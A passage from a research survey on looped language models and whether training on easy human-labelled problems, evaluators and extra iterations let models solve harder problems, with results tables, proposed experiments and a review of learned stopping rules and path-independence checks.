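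Accuracy on the easiest test had almost reached its ceiling after eight iterations, when accuracy on MMLU was only beginning to rise above chance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, accuracy rose from zero at one iteration to 35% or 42% at 32 iterations, depending on how strictly the scoring matched answers. The model also wrote out its working on GSM8K, so the gain came from looping combined with a chain of thought.

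On the tests in the table, nearly all the improvement came by iteration 16. Training had already included many different depths, so the gains mostly show a model using depths it was trained on rather than going beyond them.

Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of weights on the first 180 billion tokens. It solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 9% or 10% for Huginn at the same stage. But Huginn used much more computation per token, roughly as much in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. The comparison shows that looping improves performance for a given number of weights, but it left open whether the same is true for a given amount of computation, which was a question for later work.

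### Running past the trained loops

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on a much larger scale, with 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, with no separate prelude or coda. The stack has 24 layers in the version with 1.4 billion weights and 48 in the version with 2.6 billion. They began training with eight loops but reduced the number to four because the training error jumped and oscillated. After pretraining, they made "Thinking" versions that write out long chains of thought.

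They then tested the finished models with one to eight loops. The last four columns go beyond the training depth.

| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 41 | 60 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 64 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2 | 60 | 71 | 72 | 72 | 69 | 69 | 67 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19 | 69 | 76 | 76 | 72 | 69 | 58 | 39 |
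| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2 | 41 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 46 | 38 | 24 |

OlympiadBench and AIME contain competition problems, the sort of hard question that extra iterations are supposed to help with. The larger model lost about half its accuracy on both when it ran for twice its training depth. The smaller model gained less than one point at the fifth loop on OlympiadBench, then declined. Accuracy fell much less on multiple-choice tests. The competition problems may have been affected more because a long chain of thought gives small errors many chances to accumulate.

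The steep rise over the first few loops also needs careful interpretation, because a low score at a shallow depth may mean that the model was never trained to answer there, even if the question needs little computation. Gan and colleagues compared SanSi with a version trained to answer only after its last loop. After eight loops, SanSi scored 72.0% and the other version 70.9%, but after one loop the scores were 58.4% and 35.6%.

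Depth can change a model's safety as well as its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's responses to harmful requests became safer as loops increased, and continued to do so past the fourth loop, while its scores on other tests fell. Testing only one of these properties would give the wrong idea about the other.

Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies and found that models with and without loops stored about two bits of information per weight. But on a task that combined many arithmetic operations, three layers looped four times solved 92% of the longest problems, while twelve separate layers solved 35%. Training included problems of this length, so the task did not test extrapolation. Looping seems to help a model combine what it knows, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. Gan and colleagues give the example of a science question that SanSi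 answered incorrectly after every loop, with at least 96% confidence.

In *UpLoop*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a small gain from running more loops than the model was trained with. They converted Qwen3-4B into a looped model by fine-tuning it on about 13 billion tokens. Only the middle layers repeat, each on its own before passing its result to the next, so no layer receives input from a much later stage of processing. Learned gates limit how much each repetition can change the state, and training penalises a loop that fails to improve on the one before.

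| Loops in training | Loops in use | Average score on 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 55.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 58.07 |
| 3 | 4 | 58.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 58.70 |

The first three rows come from separately trained models, so the rise from 51.90 to 58.07 shows the value of training with more loops. Only the rise from 58.07 to 58.55 comes from running the same model for longer. That gain is less than half a point, but it is most of the improvement that training with a fourth loop gave. It is also progress, since earlier looped language models often stopped improving after two loops. However, this model ran for only one extra loop, while some puzzle networks ran for hundreds.

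### Huginn in long runs

The puzzle experiments linked whether a model can safely run for longer to how its latent state moves. Viakhirev and colleagues applied the same measurements to Huginn. Its state did not settle at any of the 2,585 tokens they tracked, which came from seven kinds of task. The gap between two nearly identical states was multiplied by 1.000 ± 0.003 from one iteration to the next. Huginn therefore belongs with the marginal models, whose states keep wandering.

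Geiping and colleagues had reported more varied behaviour. In their plots of a few prompts, the state approached a fixed point at many tokens. At others it orbited, as at the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette, or drifted in one direction. The two accounts may differ partly because they measure different things. A plot shows the path of one state, while the later measurement tests whether neighbouring states come together, which would correct a small error.

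Huginn's answers did stop changing, but the time they took had little to do with how hard the question was. On a simple test of carrying in addition, accuracy was 69% at eight iterations and zero from 32 onwards, because every question ended with the same wrong token. A rule that stopped the model once its answer was stable would have accepted all of these errors. (Earlier attempts to read intermediate steps from Huginn's latent states had found little sign of structured reasoning.)

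Viakhirev and colleagues then tried to repair the model. The penalty on final movement that had worked for small networks did not transfer to Huginn, so they used a different one:

1. Run the original model for eight iterations and record its latent state.
2. Run a copy with a small set of added weights for a random number of iterations between 16 and 128.
3. Adjust the added weights to bring the copy's state closer to the recorded one.

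These steps use no labels. The training text came from two artificial tasks, but the repair also worked on some related tasks that were not in training. At 128 iterations, accuracy at copying digits rose from zero to 100% in all ten training runs, and accuracy at repeating letters rose from zero to 51%.

The repair made long runs safer, but further iterations never raised accuracy on harder problems. In the proposal's terms, it achieved depth-safety but not depth extrapolation. The repair trains the copy to match the state that the original model reaches after eight iterations, so the copy learns to preserve an early answer. None of the changes the researchers tried enabled the model to solve one task, which required following a chain of pointers.

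Long runs can also make reasoning in text worse. In the same study, the score of an open model trained to write out its reasoning fell from 82% to zero as it was allowed more tokens. The failures look alike, but their mechanisms may differ.

### Hard problems in the training text

The proposal assumes that a model learns only from problems people can label reliably, which is not true of any of the pretrained models. Huginn's training data included code and scientific writing, and each document supplied the correct next token whether its subject was easy or hard. Ouro's later training included 8.3 million worked examples, 3.5 million of them in mathematics. UpLoop started from a model that had already been pretrained at large scale.

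Suppose such a model solves a competition problem with four loops but not with one. It may have learned a procedure from easy problems and used the extra loops to run it for longer, or it may have learned the procedure from solutions to other competition problems and need four loops to run it. The accuracy curve would look the same in either case, but easy labels would have been enough only in the first.

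If easy labels mostly draw out skills the model already learned in pretraining, as Hase suggested, they can work only for skills found somewhere in the pretraining text. But the supervision problem is most serious for tasks that nobody has solved, and that text contains no solutions to them.

Kohli and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with their small models because they generated every fact and question themselves. This meant using a tiny artificial language with one symbol for each entity and relation, and they do not claim that their results transfer directly to large models.

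SanSi's liar chains fall between these extremes. The labelled chains had at most eight steps. On longer chains, the same trained model went from guessing after one loop to 72.6% after eight loops. The loops clearly contributed, but it is unclear how much pretraining contributed. Easy labels and a loop were not enough for SmolLM2, a model of similar size without looped pretraining, which gained nothing when the researchers added loops and trained it on the same general set of questions.

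A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same looped language model, the first only on labels for easy problems and the second also on correct labels for hard problems. Researchers would then test both on new hard problems with several different loop counts. If the proposal is right, the first copy should catch up with the second as the number of loops increases. If the gap stays the same at every depth, the second copy learned something from the hard labels that extra iterations cannot replace. The Huginn, Ouro and UpLoop projects aimed instead to make language models more capable for their size.

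## Experiments on supervising hard tasks with easy labels

Researchers can test whether easy labels are enough for hard problems by training one copy of a pretrained model on easy labelled problems and another on hard ones, then testing both on new hard problems. Most of these experiments use ordinary language models, which have no loop, so they show how well easy labels work without extra iterations.

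### Easy questions as training for hard ones

Hase and colleagues measured what they call the supervision gap recovered:

(E − U) / (H − U)

E, H and U are all accuracies on hard test questions. E is measured after training on easy labels, H after training on hard labels, and U with no labels. If E is 58%, H is 60% and U is 50%, easy labels recover 80% of the gap between U and H. A score of 100% means that easy labels worked as well as hard ones, though the model may still get most hard questions wrong.

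| Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| Science, maths and computing exams | High school | College |
| General-knowledge trivia | Combine 1 or 2 facts | Combine 4 or 5 facts |
| Maths word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

The researchers repeated the comparison with other measures of hardness, such as expert ratings, question length, and how much training smaller models needed to answer the question. The hardest questions by one measure were often not the hardest by another.

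Llama-2-70B, a language model from 2023, recovered 70% to 100% of the gap with only eight or ten easy examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on 160 easy examples gave similar results on three of the four sets, but easy examples carried over less well on the fourth, which consisted of maths word problems. The harder problems in that set are those that take more steps, which is the kind of difficulty that extra iterations are supposed to address.

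The benefit also shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, labelled examples from grade 8 recovered 74% of the gap and examples from grade 3 recovered 57%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy labels mostly draw out skills from pretraining, which fits the fact that ten school questions can't teach college physics. They add that this works about equally well for easy and hard questions. The examples did more than show the model how to format its answers, since trivially simple questions in the same format did not have the same effect. However, some of the hard test questions may have been in the pretraining text, and people already knew the answers to all of them, so the study can't show what happens on questions that nobody has solved.

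### Easy correct labels or hard faulty ones

When hard problems are difficult to label correctly, a model can be trained on error-prone labels for hard problems or more accurate labels for easy ones. Hase and colleagues compared the two on the exam questions, assuming that labellers make mistakes twice as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Training on easy questions worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

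Burns and colleagues studied the faulty labels directly, using a weak model in place of the human labeller. They also measured a recovered gap, but started from the weak model's accuracy, which can make the labels look more useful than they are. Suppose the weak model scores 40%, and the strong model scores 55% both without labels and after training on the weak model's labels, and 60% after training on correct labels. The weak labels have added nothing, yet they appear to recover 75% of the gap. Hase and colleagues avoided this by starting from the strong model's accuracy without labels.

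*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones. To address this, it proposes learning from a model's internal activity which weak labels to trust and discarding the rest. This brings training on weak labels closer to training on easy labels alone.

A theoretical study, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), suggests how correct labels for easier examples could teach a harder skill. Some examples contain both a simple clue and a subtle one. A weak model labels these examples correctly using only the simple clue. A strong model trained on those labels can also learn the subtle clue, then use it where the simple one is absent. This requires the easy examples to involve the harder skill to some extent. Mazes without loops don't meet this requirement when the harder skill is comparing two routes, because they have only one route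 between any two points.

### An evaluator trained on easy solutions

Judging a solution is often easier than finding one. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a second model, an evaluator, to score solutions, and tested whether it could also score solutions to harder problems. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, with solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

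The evaluator can improve answers without further training. The generator, the model that writes solutions, attempts each problem many times, and the system adds up the evaluator's scores for each final answer and chooses the one with the highest total. If seven attempts arrive at 12 with a score of 0.1 each, and three arrive at 15 with 0.6 each, the system chooses 15, with a total of 1.8 against 0.7, although a majority vote would choose 12.

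The best system solved 52.5% of 500 test problems from all five levels by using an evaluator on 1,024 attempts per problem. Generators trained on the same easy levels solved at most 46.0% with majority voting over 256 attempts. The evaluator's advantage over majority voting was larger on the hard levels than on the easy ones.

Sun and colleagues also used evaluators to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, including on the hard questions that came without answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that a model with 7 billion weights solved on its first attempt, for two sources of solutions to easy training problems.

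| Training solutions | Stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PRM800K | After | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | Before | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | After | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The last model solved 34.0% of all test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier model trained on every level. But most of the gain came on the easy levels. Judging from the percentages, about 262 of the 500 problems were hard, so reinforcement learning added about seven solved hard problems in one case and three in the other. The results from choosing among many attempts are stronger evidence that the evaluator's judgement carried over to hard problems.

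The same approach worked on programming problems. An evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-weight generator. The share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems rose from 0 to 3%. Training the generator on all levels, without an evaluator, resulted in shares of 5% and 2%.

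Evaluators can also have trouble with unfamiliar problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that evaluators trained on simpler datasets perform poorly on questions from harder ones. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that evaluators trained on final results score easy lines of reasoning above hard ones, because easy ones are more often correct. When a problem can only be solved by a hard line of reasoning, such an evaluator may give a higher score to a familiar but incorrect one.

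### Later tests across difficulty levels

The largest retest found much less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, let models rather than people decide which questions were hard. They took the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

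Here θ is the ability of a model and β is the difficulty of a question. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a 27% chance on a question one unit harder. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions by β into ten equal groups, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but their accuracy fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the difference in difficulty was large, fine-tuned models were sometimes less accurate than the same models without fine-tuning. This pattern held across seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

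Several differences between the studies help explain the conflict with Hase and colleagues, including what they mean by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. Their hardest group can therefore contain questions that people find easy. Difficulty for people matters more for supervision, because it determines which questions people can label, including those that models get wrong.

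They also tested wider gaps in difficulty by dividing questions into ten groups, which allows a comparison between the easiest tenth and the hardest tenth. Most earlier studies used two or three groups. The results are consistent with the decline that Hase and colleagues saw with third-grade questions.

The studies also measure success differently. Kordi and colleagues measure the gain over a model with no fine-tuning, while Hase and colleagues measure the share of the gain from hard labels that easy labels also provide. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training at any difficulty level, including the hard ones. By their measure this is a failure to generalise, but it is no evidence that hard labels would have worked better. Their models had also been trained to follow instructions already, so a few labelled examples probably had less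 unused ability to bring out than in the base model Hase and colleagues used.

How much problem difficulty matters also depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) found that models trained only on the hardest problems made poor progress and that models learned the most from problems of intermediate difficulty. Difficulty mattered less in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), where a teacher model gave a student model guidance on the student's own attempts. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard ones gave final average scores within two points of each other, though a mixture of difficulties generally did better than either. Unlike human labellers, the teacher could provide useful guidance at both extremes.

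### Hard questions without answers

Hard questions can be useful even when nobody has answered them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, combined 2,000 easy labelled maths problems with 18,000 harder ones whose answers they withheld. Their method, EasyRL, works as follows:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on the easy problems.
2. Have it answer each hard problem twice. If the two answers agree, treat the shared answer as a label.
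3. Where the answers conflict only moderately, ask the model to review them and choose. Set the most uncertain problems aside.
4. Train on the human labels and the new ones together, then return to the problems set aside. Do this for three rounds.

The table gives average percentage accuracy on five maths tests.

| Model | No training | Easy labels only | EasyRL | Labels for all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
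| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6 | 35.7 | 40.3 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.5 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 49.5 |

Training on easy labels alone gave about 45% of the benefit of labelling everything, although the fully labelled set was also ten times as large. Adding the unlabelled hard problems gave slightly more than the full benefit.

Agreement between two answers is weaker evidence than a label, because a model can make the same mistake twice and then learn it. Yu and colleagues mainly ran their experiments in domains with checkable answers. Some of the gain in the table may come from skills that almost any further training would bring out. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or incorrect, while Llama models do not. On a Llama model, EasyRL raised average accuracy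 only from 21.4% to 24.9%.

### Feedback on steps and on answers

Sun and colleagues' best evaluators learned from marks on individual steps as well as on final answers. A person can mark the third line of a written solution as wrong even if the last line is right. This feedback requires the model to write its reasoning in steps that people can read, and even then it does not always work. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many methods tried for rewarding individual steps was effective.

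Nobody can mark latent states in this way because, as *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out, they have no observable correct value. The paper also notes that training on the final answer alone does not guarantee that latent states correspond to meaningful steps. *LoopRPT* (2026) adds that a reward for the final answer makes it hard to tell which iterations to credit.

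Researchers have three main substitutes. They can apply the answer label after every iteration, which helped SanSi slightly but encouraged guessing in Chen's path experiment. They can also train each state towards a machine-supplied target, or translate each state into text for another model to grade.

*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes its training targets from a teacher model's representation of written reasoning. After this training, some of the hidden states in its examples corresponded to the correct intermediate numbers, such as 80 and 160 in a problem about sheep. *LanteRn* (2026), which deals with reasoning about images, takes its targets from the model's own image encoder because they are long lists of numbers that people can't write down.

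*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) uses ordinary labels for the steps instead. It adds a small readout that must predict each intermediate result from the hidden state, and removes it after training. The loss is

answer loss + λ × average step loss

where λ sets the weight of the steps. For a ball under one of five cups, the step labels would be the position of the ball after each swap. The paper introduced this readout because models trained only on final answers solved just a few steps.

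Step labels of this kind suit the proposal because people usually know the steps of easy problems as well as the answers. But they tie the model to the human method. For example, if people label which points a path can reach after one link, two links, three links and so on, a loop trained to match these labels would advance one link per iteration. It would not learn the much faster doubling method from complexity theory.

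The remaining substitute is a grader. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) describes an earlier system, LSRL, that translated Huginn's state into text at each depth and had GPT-4.1 nano score the text. This raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems by about four points. The grader receives only the text, so its feedback is less reliable when the text doesn't match what the state does in later iterations.

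### Comparing the three routes

| Route | What people label | What has to carry over | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out pretrained skills | Answers to easy questions | The use of skills the model already has | Skills missing from pretraining |
| Evaluator | Solutions to easy problems, or their steps | A standard for judging solutions | No attempt is right, or the right one looks wrong |
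| Iteration | Answers to easy problems | A procedure that can run for longer | Problems that need a new kind of step |

The routes can be combined. An evaluator can only choose among the solutions it receives, and a loop that runs longer might produce better ones. An evaluator could also help decide which iteration's answer to keep.

It is hard to tell whether extra iterations of a pretrained looped model run a procedure for longer or bring out a preference that was already there. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) studied this question in *Learning from Recurrence*, using a version of OLMo-2-1B that they had converted into a looped model. Going from one pass to four raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 41% to 56%. Yet the most likely next token stayed the same through all four passes at 95.6% of positions. Where it changed, the new token had almost always been among the top five after the first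 pass.

This favours the view that the extra passes mostly choose between options to which the model already assigns high probability. The passes could still be doing calculation, because the right digit in a sum may be among the top five candidates before the model has computed which one is right. Changing a few tokens can also redirect a whole solution.

The researchers then trained the repeated block on the model's own four-pass solutions without checking whether they were correct, so this step needed no answer labels. Four-pass accuracy rose to 62.7%. Training on one-pass solutions instead raised it to 59.3%, so roughly half of the gain did not depend on the extra passes. Nobody has shown that the method works on questions harder than any labelled ones.

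### Which tasks suit more iterations

Someone overseeing the million lines of code that Burns and colleagues imagined might ask whether a password can ever reach a log file. Answering requires following the password from one variable to the next, and the rules for each step are the same in short and long programs. People could label short programs reliably, and a model trained on those labels could in principle loop more times to follow longer chains, if it could also handle the larger input.

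The overseer might also ask whether the code does what the user wanted. That depends on what the user meant and on side effects the user never thought about, and running the recurrent block more times won't supply this information.

Long deductions with fixed rules are the natural candidates for the iteration route, but ordinary software can often carry them out already. Existing tools trace data through programs, and a proof checker can replace human labels in formal mathematics. The route would be most useful where people apply by hand stable rules that nobody has managed to program. One example might be deciding whether a long contract permits a payment when its clauses refer to one another and its exceptions have exceptions. Lawyers could label short contracts, but a long one might contain a conflict between clauses that no short one had, and resolving it could take judgement rather than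 more steps.

The effect of extra loops on looped language models varies by task. *LEV* (2026) tested a looped model that makes decisions in several areas. Going from one loop to four added 19 points on language understanding and nothing on two tests of taste. On 12.6% of questions in another test, the model was right at some shallower depth but wrong at the deepest.

New concepts and values are a poor fit for a similar reason. People might agree about ordinary breaches of privacy and label them reliably, but those labels may not settle what privacy requires when a system can infer an illness from someone's shopping. Extra iterations can let a model apply a standard through a longer argument, but they can't determine what the standard should be in a case that the people who set it never considered.

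Many of the research judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues are of this kind, and they consider it unclear whether existing proposals for scalable oversight work for such judgements. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues call the assumption behind splitting a task into parts that people can check the "part-to-complete generalization" hypothesis. It holds that if the solutions to the parts are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too, and they call for researchers to measure whether this is so. If the hypothesis is right, a loop could take on the long deductions within a task while people judged the other parts.

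### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train a recurrent-depth model only on easy human labels and compare it with the other routes. *DART* (2026) partly connects the two literatures. It trains recurrent networks for easy-to-hard generalization and discusses Sun and colleagues, but it focuses on learning algorithms for logical tasks. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) lists as an unsolved problem how best to build models that can solve harder problems than those in training by running for longer.

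The closest result comes from Williams and Tureci, who trained Ouro by reinforcement learning on MATH problems with known answers and tested it on harder competition problems. Their method, RLTT, spreads the reward for a correct answer over all the loops instead of applying it only to the last. Of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2026 AIME competitions, the larger Ouro model solved 6 before training, 10 after standard reinforcement learning and 18 after RLTT.

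This gain came from training on answer labels alone, and the test problems were harder than most of those in training. But the training problems came from all levels of MATH, so they included some labelled hard problems. The model also had to write out its reasoning within 3,072 tokens, and Williams and Tureci identify RLTT's main advantage as reaching answers in fewer tokens. Some of the 18 solutions may therefore have succeeded because they fit within the limit.

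A direct test would extend the comparison of two looped models suggested earlier. It would need several features that existing studies have only separately:

- People label the easy problems, with whatever mistakes they naturally make, and the same people also try to label the hard ones.
- Experts with much more time establish the hard answers and keep them for the final test. The problems must be newer than the pretraining text.
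- Some hard problems need only more steps, while others need a step that never occurs in the easy ones.
- Separate copies of one looped model receive no labels, easy labels, the faulty hard labels or correct hard labels. Another system adds an evaluator trained on easy solutions.
- The researchers choose the number of loops without using the hard answers, and give every method the same amount of computation.
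- They repeat each training run, since runs that do equally well on easy problems can differ widely on hard ones.

These experiments test whether increasing the number of loops changes how much of the supervision gap the model recovers. The invented numbers below show two possible outcomes for a model trained with four loops.

| Outcome | Loops | No labels | Easy labels | Hard labels | Gap recovered |
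|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| A | 8 | 22% | 38% | 42% | 80% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 8 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The proposal predicts outcome A, in which the extra loops make up for much of what the model would have learned from hard labels. In outcome B, the loops add ten points whether the model was trained on easy or hard labels. The results would support the proposal only if accuracy after training on easy labels rose along with the percentage recovered, because the percentage could also rise if running more loops only made the model trained on hard labels less accurate.

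## Judging answers to hard problems when no labels exist

In all these experiments, somebody already knew the answers to the hard problems. In real use, an overseer would run the model past its training depth on a problem that nobody could label, and would have to decide when to stop it and whether to rely on its answer.

### Learned stopping rules

Researchers first designed stopping rules to save computation. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit to a recurrent network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each iteration. The network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after three iterations and returns an average of its three outputs, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

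Without a penalty for computation time, the network would tend to run for as long as possible, so Graves added one to the training loss. With a small enough penalty, the average error on a parity task was below 5%, compared with almost 40% for a network without the halting unit. But the network's behaviour depended heavily on the size of the penalty, which the experimenter has to pick by hand. Another version penalised the expected number of iterations. Networks trained this way put most of the halting probability on the first iteration, which kept the expected number low, but they continued computing and made the last output so large that it dominated the average. A halting unit's output therefore depends on what training rewarded, and may not show whether the computation has finished.

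*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) made stopping random. After iteration n, the network stops with probability λ(n) if it has not stopped already. If λ is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for the first three iterations, the chance of stopping at the third is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. Training reduces the expected error over all possible stopping times, and a second loss term keeps the distribution of those times close to a preset one.

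"PonderNet: Learning to Ponder" tests a learned stopping rule on parity, using inputs of 96 numbers. Training inputs had up to 48 non-zero numbers, and test inputs had 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on these harder inputs, while Graves's method did no better than guessing. PonderNet also used about five iterations, nearly twice as many as in a test without harder problems. So a stopping rule learned from easy labelled examples can work on harder problems of the same size, at least on this task.

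Ouro's exit gate learned from a different signal. For each token of training text, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the latest loop had reduced the prediction error. They then trained the gate towards this probability of continuing:

1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (improvement − 0.005)))

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 99%, and no improvement gives 44%. With the gate, the model reached 66% accuracy on MMLU using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% using all four. A simpler rule, which stopped the model when its latent state moved by less than a set distance, scored within one or two points of the gate. Stopping early can lower scores more on other tests. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites an evaluation by InferMatrixLab in which the smaller Ouro model, at one gate setting, used about 55% of the loops on GSM8K and scored 7.35 points lower.

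The gate estimates whether another loop would help, not whether the answer is right. If a model lacks a fact it needs, more loops won't help, and even a perfect gate would stop it at a wrong answer.

A halting unit can also learn to predict whether the current answer is correct. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on whether the current Sudoku grid matched the solution. This is closer to what an overseer wants, but under the proposal the unit would train only on easy problems. To check whether the model's answers generalize to hard problems, the overseer would have to assume that the unit's predictions also generalize.

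Early stopping can also fail because the readout was never trained on the kind of state it receives. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) examined models whose readout was trained on a weighted mixture of states from several iterations. Giving the readout only the last state made text prediction worse by about 0.2 bits per byte, even at full depth. Models trained with a separate loss for each iteration did not have this problem.

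### Waiting until the answer stops changing

Huginn can stop early without a halting unit. At each token, Geiping and colleagues compared the model's predictions after successive iterations and stopped when the KL divergence between them fell below 0.0005. The model took about 3.5 more iterations on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. With this rule, its score on a conversation test barely changed, from 5.63 to 5.56.

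This rule measures how fast the prediction is changing, and a slow change can still reverse an answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, and each iteration adds one percentage point. The divergence between 30% and 31% is about 0.00024, so the rule stops the model while its answer is still "no". Twenty more iterations would have taken "yes" to 51%.

Waiting longer doesn't help if the stable answer is wrong, as it was when Huginn gave the same wrong token to every addition question. Stable answers can also be wrong in written reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was repeatedly prompted for its current answer while it worked out a cosine. It gave a placeholder before doing any real work and kept giving it for nearly half the run. It later reached the correct value, −24/25. On another problem, the right answer appeared only at the last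 prompt.

An answer can also be stable because later iterations hardly affect it. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* cites a study by Olszowiec and colleagues of eight looped models. In most of them, the top choice for the large majority of generated tokens was already final after one iteration, and Ouro's gate opened several iterations after the answer was fixed. If a model gives the same answer from the first iteration onwards, we can't use stability to tell an easy question from a confident mistake.

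Confidence has a similar weakness, although choosing the most confident iteration worked well in the 2021 puzzle experiments. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that Ouro models were more confident at every iteration with heavy noise than without it, and settled on their top token earlier. Noise adds no information about the question, so neither change is evidence of a better answer.

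A few labels can help choose the depth. Viakhirev and colleagues used 30 labelled examples to set the number of iterations and recovered Huginn's best accuracy on simple tests. But each task needed its own setting, and a depth that suits easy examples may be too shallow for hard ones.

### Agreement between different starting states

When one run settles on a wrong answer, runs from other starting states might expose the mistake. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) studied this possibility in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. A model is path independent if, for a given problem, it ends up behaving the same way from any starting state. For example, the update z(t+1) = z(t)/2 + 3 is path independent because it approaches 6 from any starting value, but z(t+1) = z(t) + 1 is not, because its result depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

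Their measure needs no labels:

1. Run the model on problems A and B from its usual starting state, and record both final states.
2. Run A again from B's final state, and B from A's.
3. For each problem, compare the old and new final states by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

The average is the agreement score. For the main comparisons, the researchers used ten starting states per problem.

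They trained networks on 32-digit prefix sums and 9×9 mazes, then tested them on larger problems. For each method of training on prefix sums, they built 12 networks with different depths, learning rates and normalization. Networks with higher agreement scores were more accurate when they ran for much longer than in training. Path-dependent networks tended to lose accuracy in long runs, even on problems of the size they had trained on. Agreement and accuracy were also correlated on three other tasks: recognising blurred digits, inverting matrices and copying information in graphs.

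The researchers then searched for starting states that would make each network produce wrong answers. The table covers 500 examples per task, with 13×13 mazes and 64-digit strings.

| Network | Agreement | Accuracy | Agreement after search | Accuracy after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path-independent, mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path-dependent, prefix sums | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
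| Path-independent, prefix sums | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The first row shows that low agreement does not mean most answers are wrong. However, that network ran for the number of iterations that gave the best test accuracy, and an overseer without labels could not have identified that number.

Anil and colleagues tested whether path independence causes better performance by retraining the 12 prefix-sum networks in three ways. Starting half of the training examples from random states raised both agreement and accuracy, as did randomly varying the number of iterations. Adding a penalty for agreement lowered both. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, although varying the number of iterations also directly prepares a network for long runs. Some networks trained with random starting states and only six iterations did badly when run for six iterations. With many more iterations,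 they were perfect on 32-digit strings and almost perfect on 64-digit ones.

The most useful result for an overseer is that, among the networks trained with random starting states, correct answers mostly had high agreement and wrong answers low agreement, on both familiar and harder strings. Anil and colleagues suggest using agreement as a check that needs no labels. But low agreement almost always came from the state diverging, so the check may not detect a stable computation that follows the wrong rule.

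If a loop settles on 2x from every starting state but the right answer is 3x, every run will give the same wrong answer. Knutson and colleagues borrowed a maze network from Anil's group that had been trained for path independence, and it still failed on some small mazes after a slight change to the start position.

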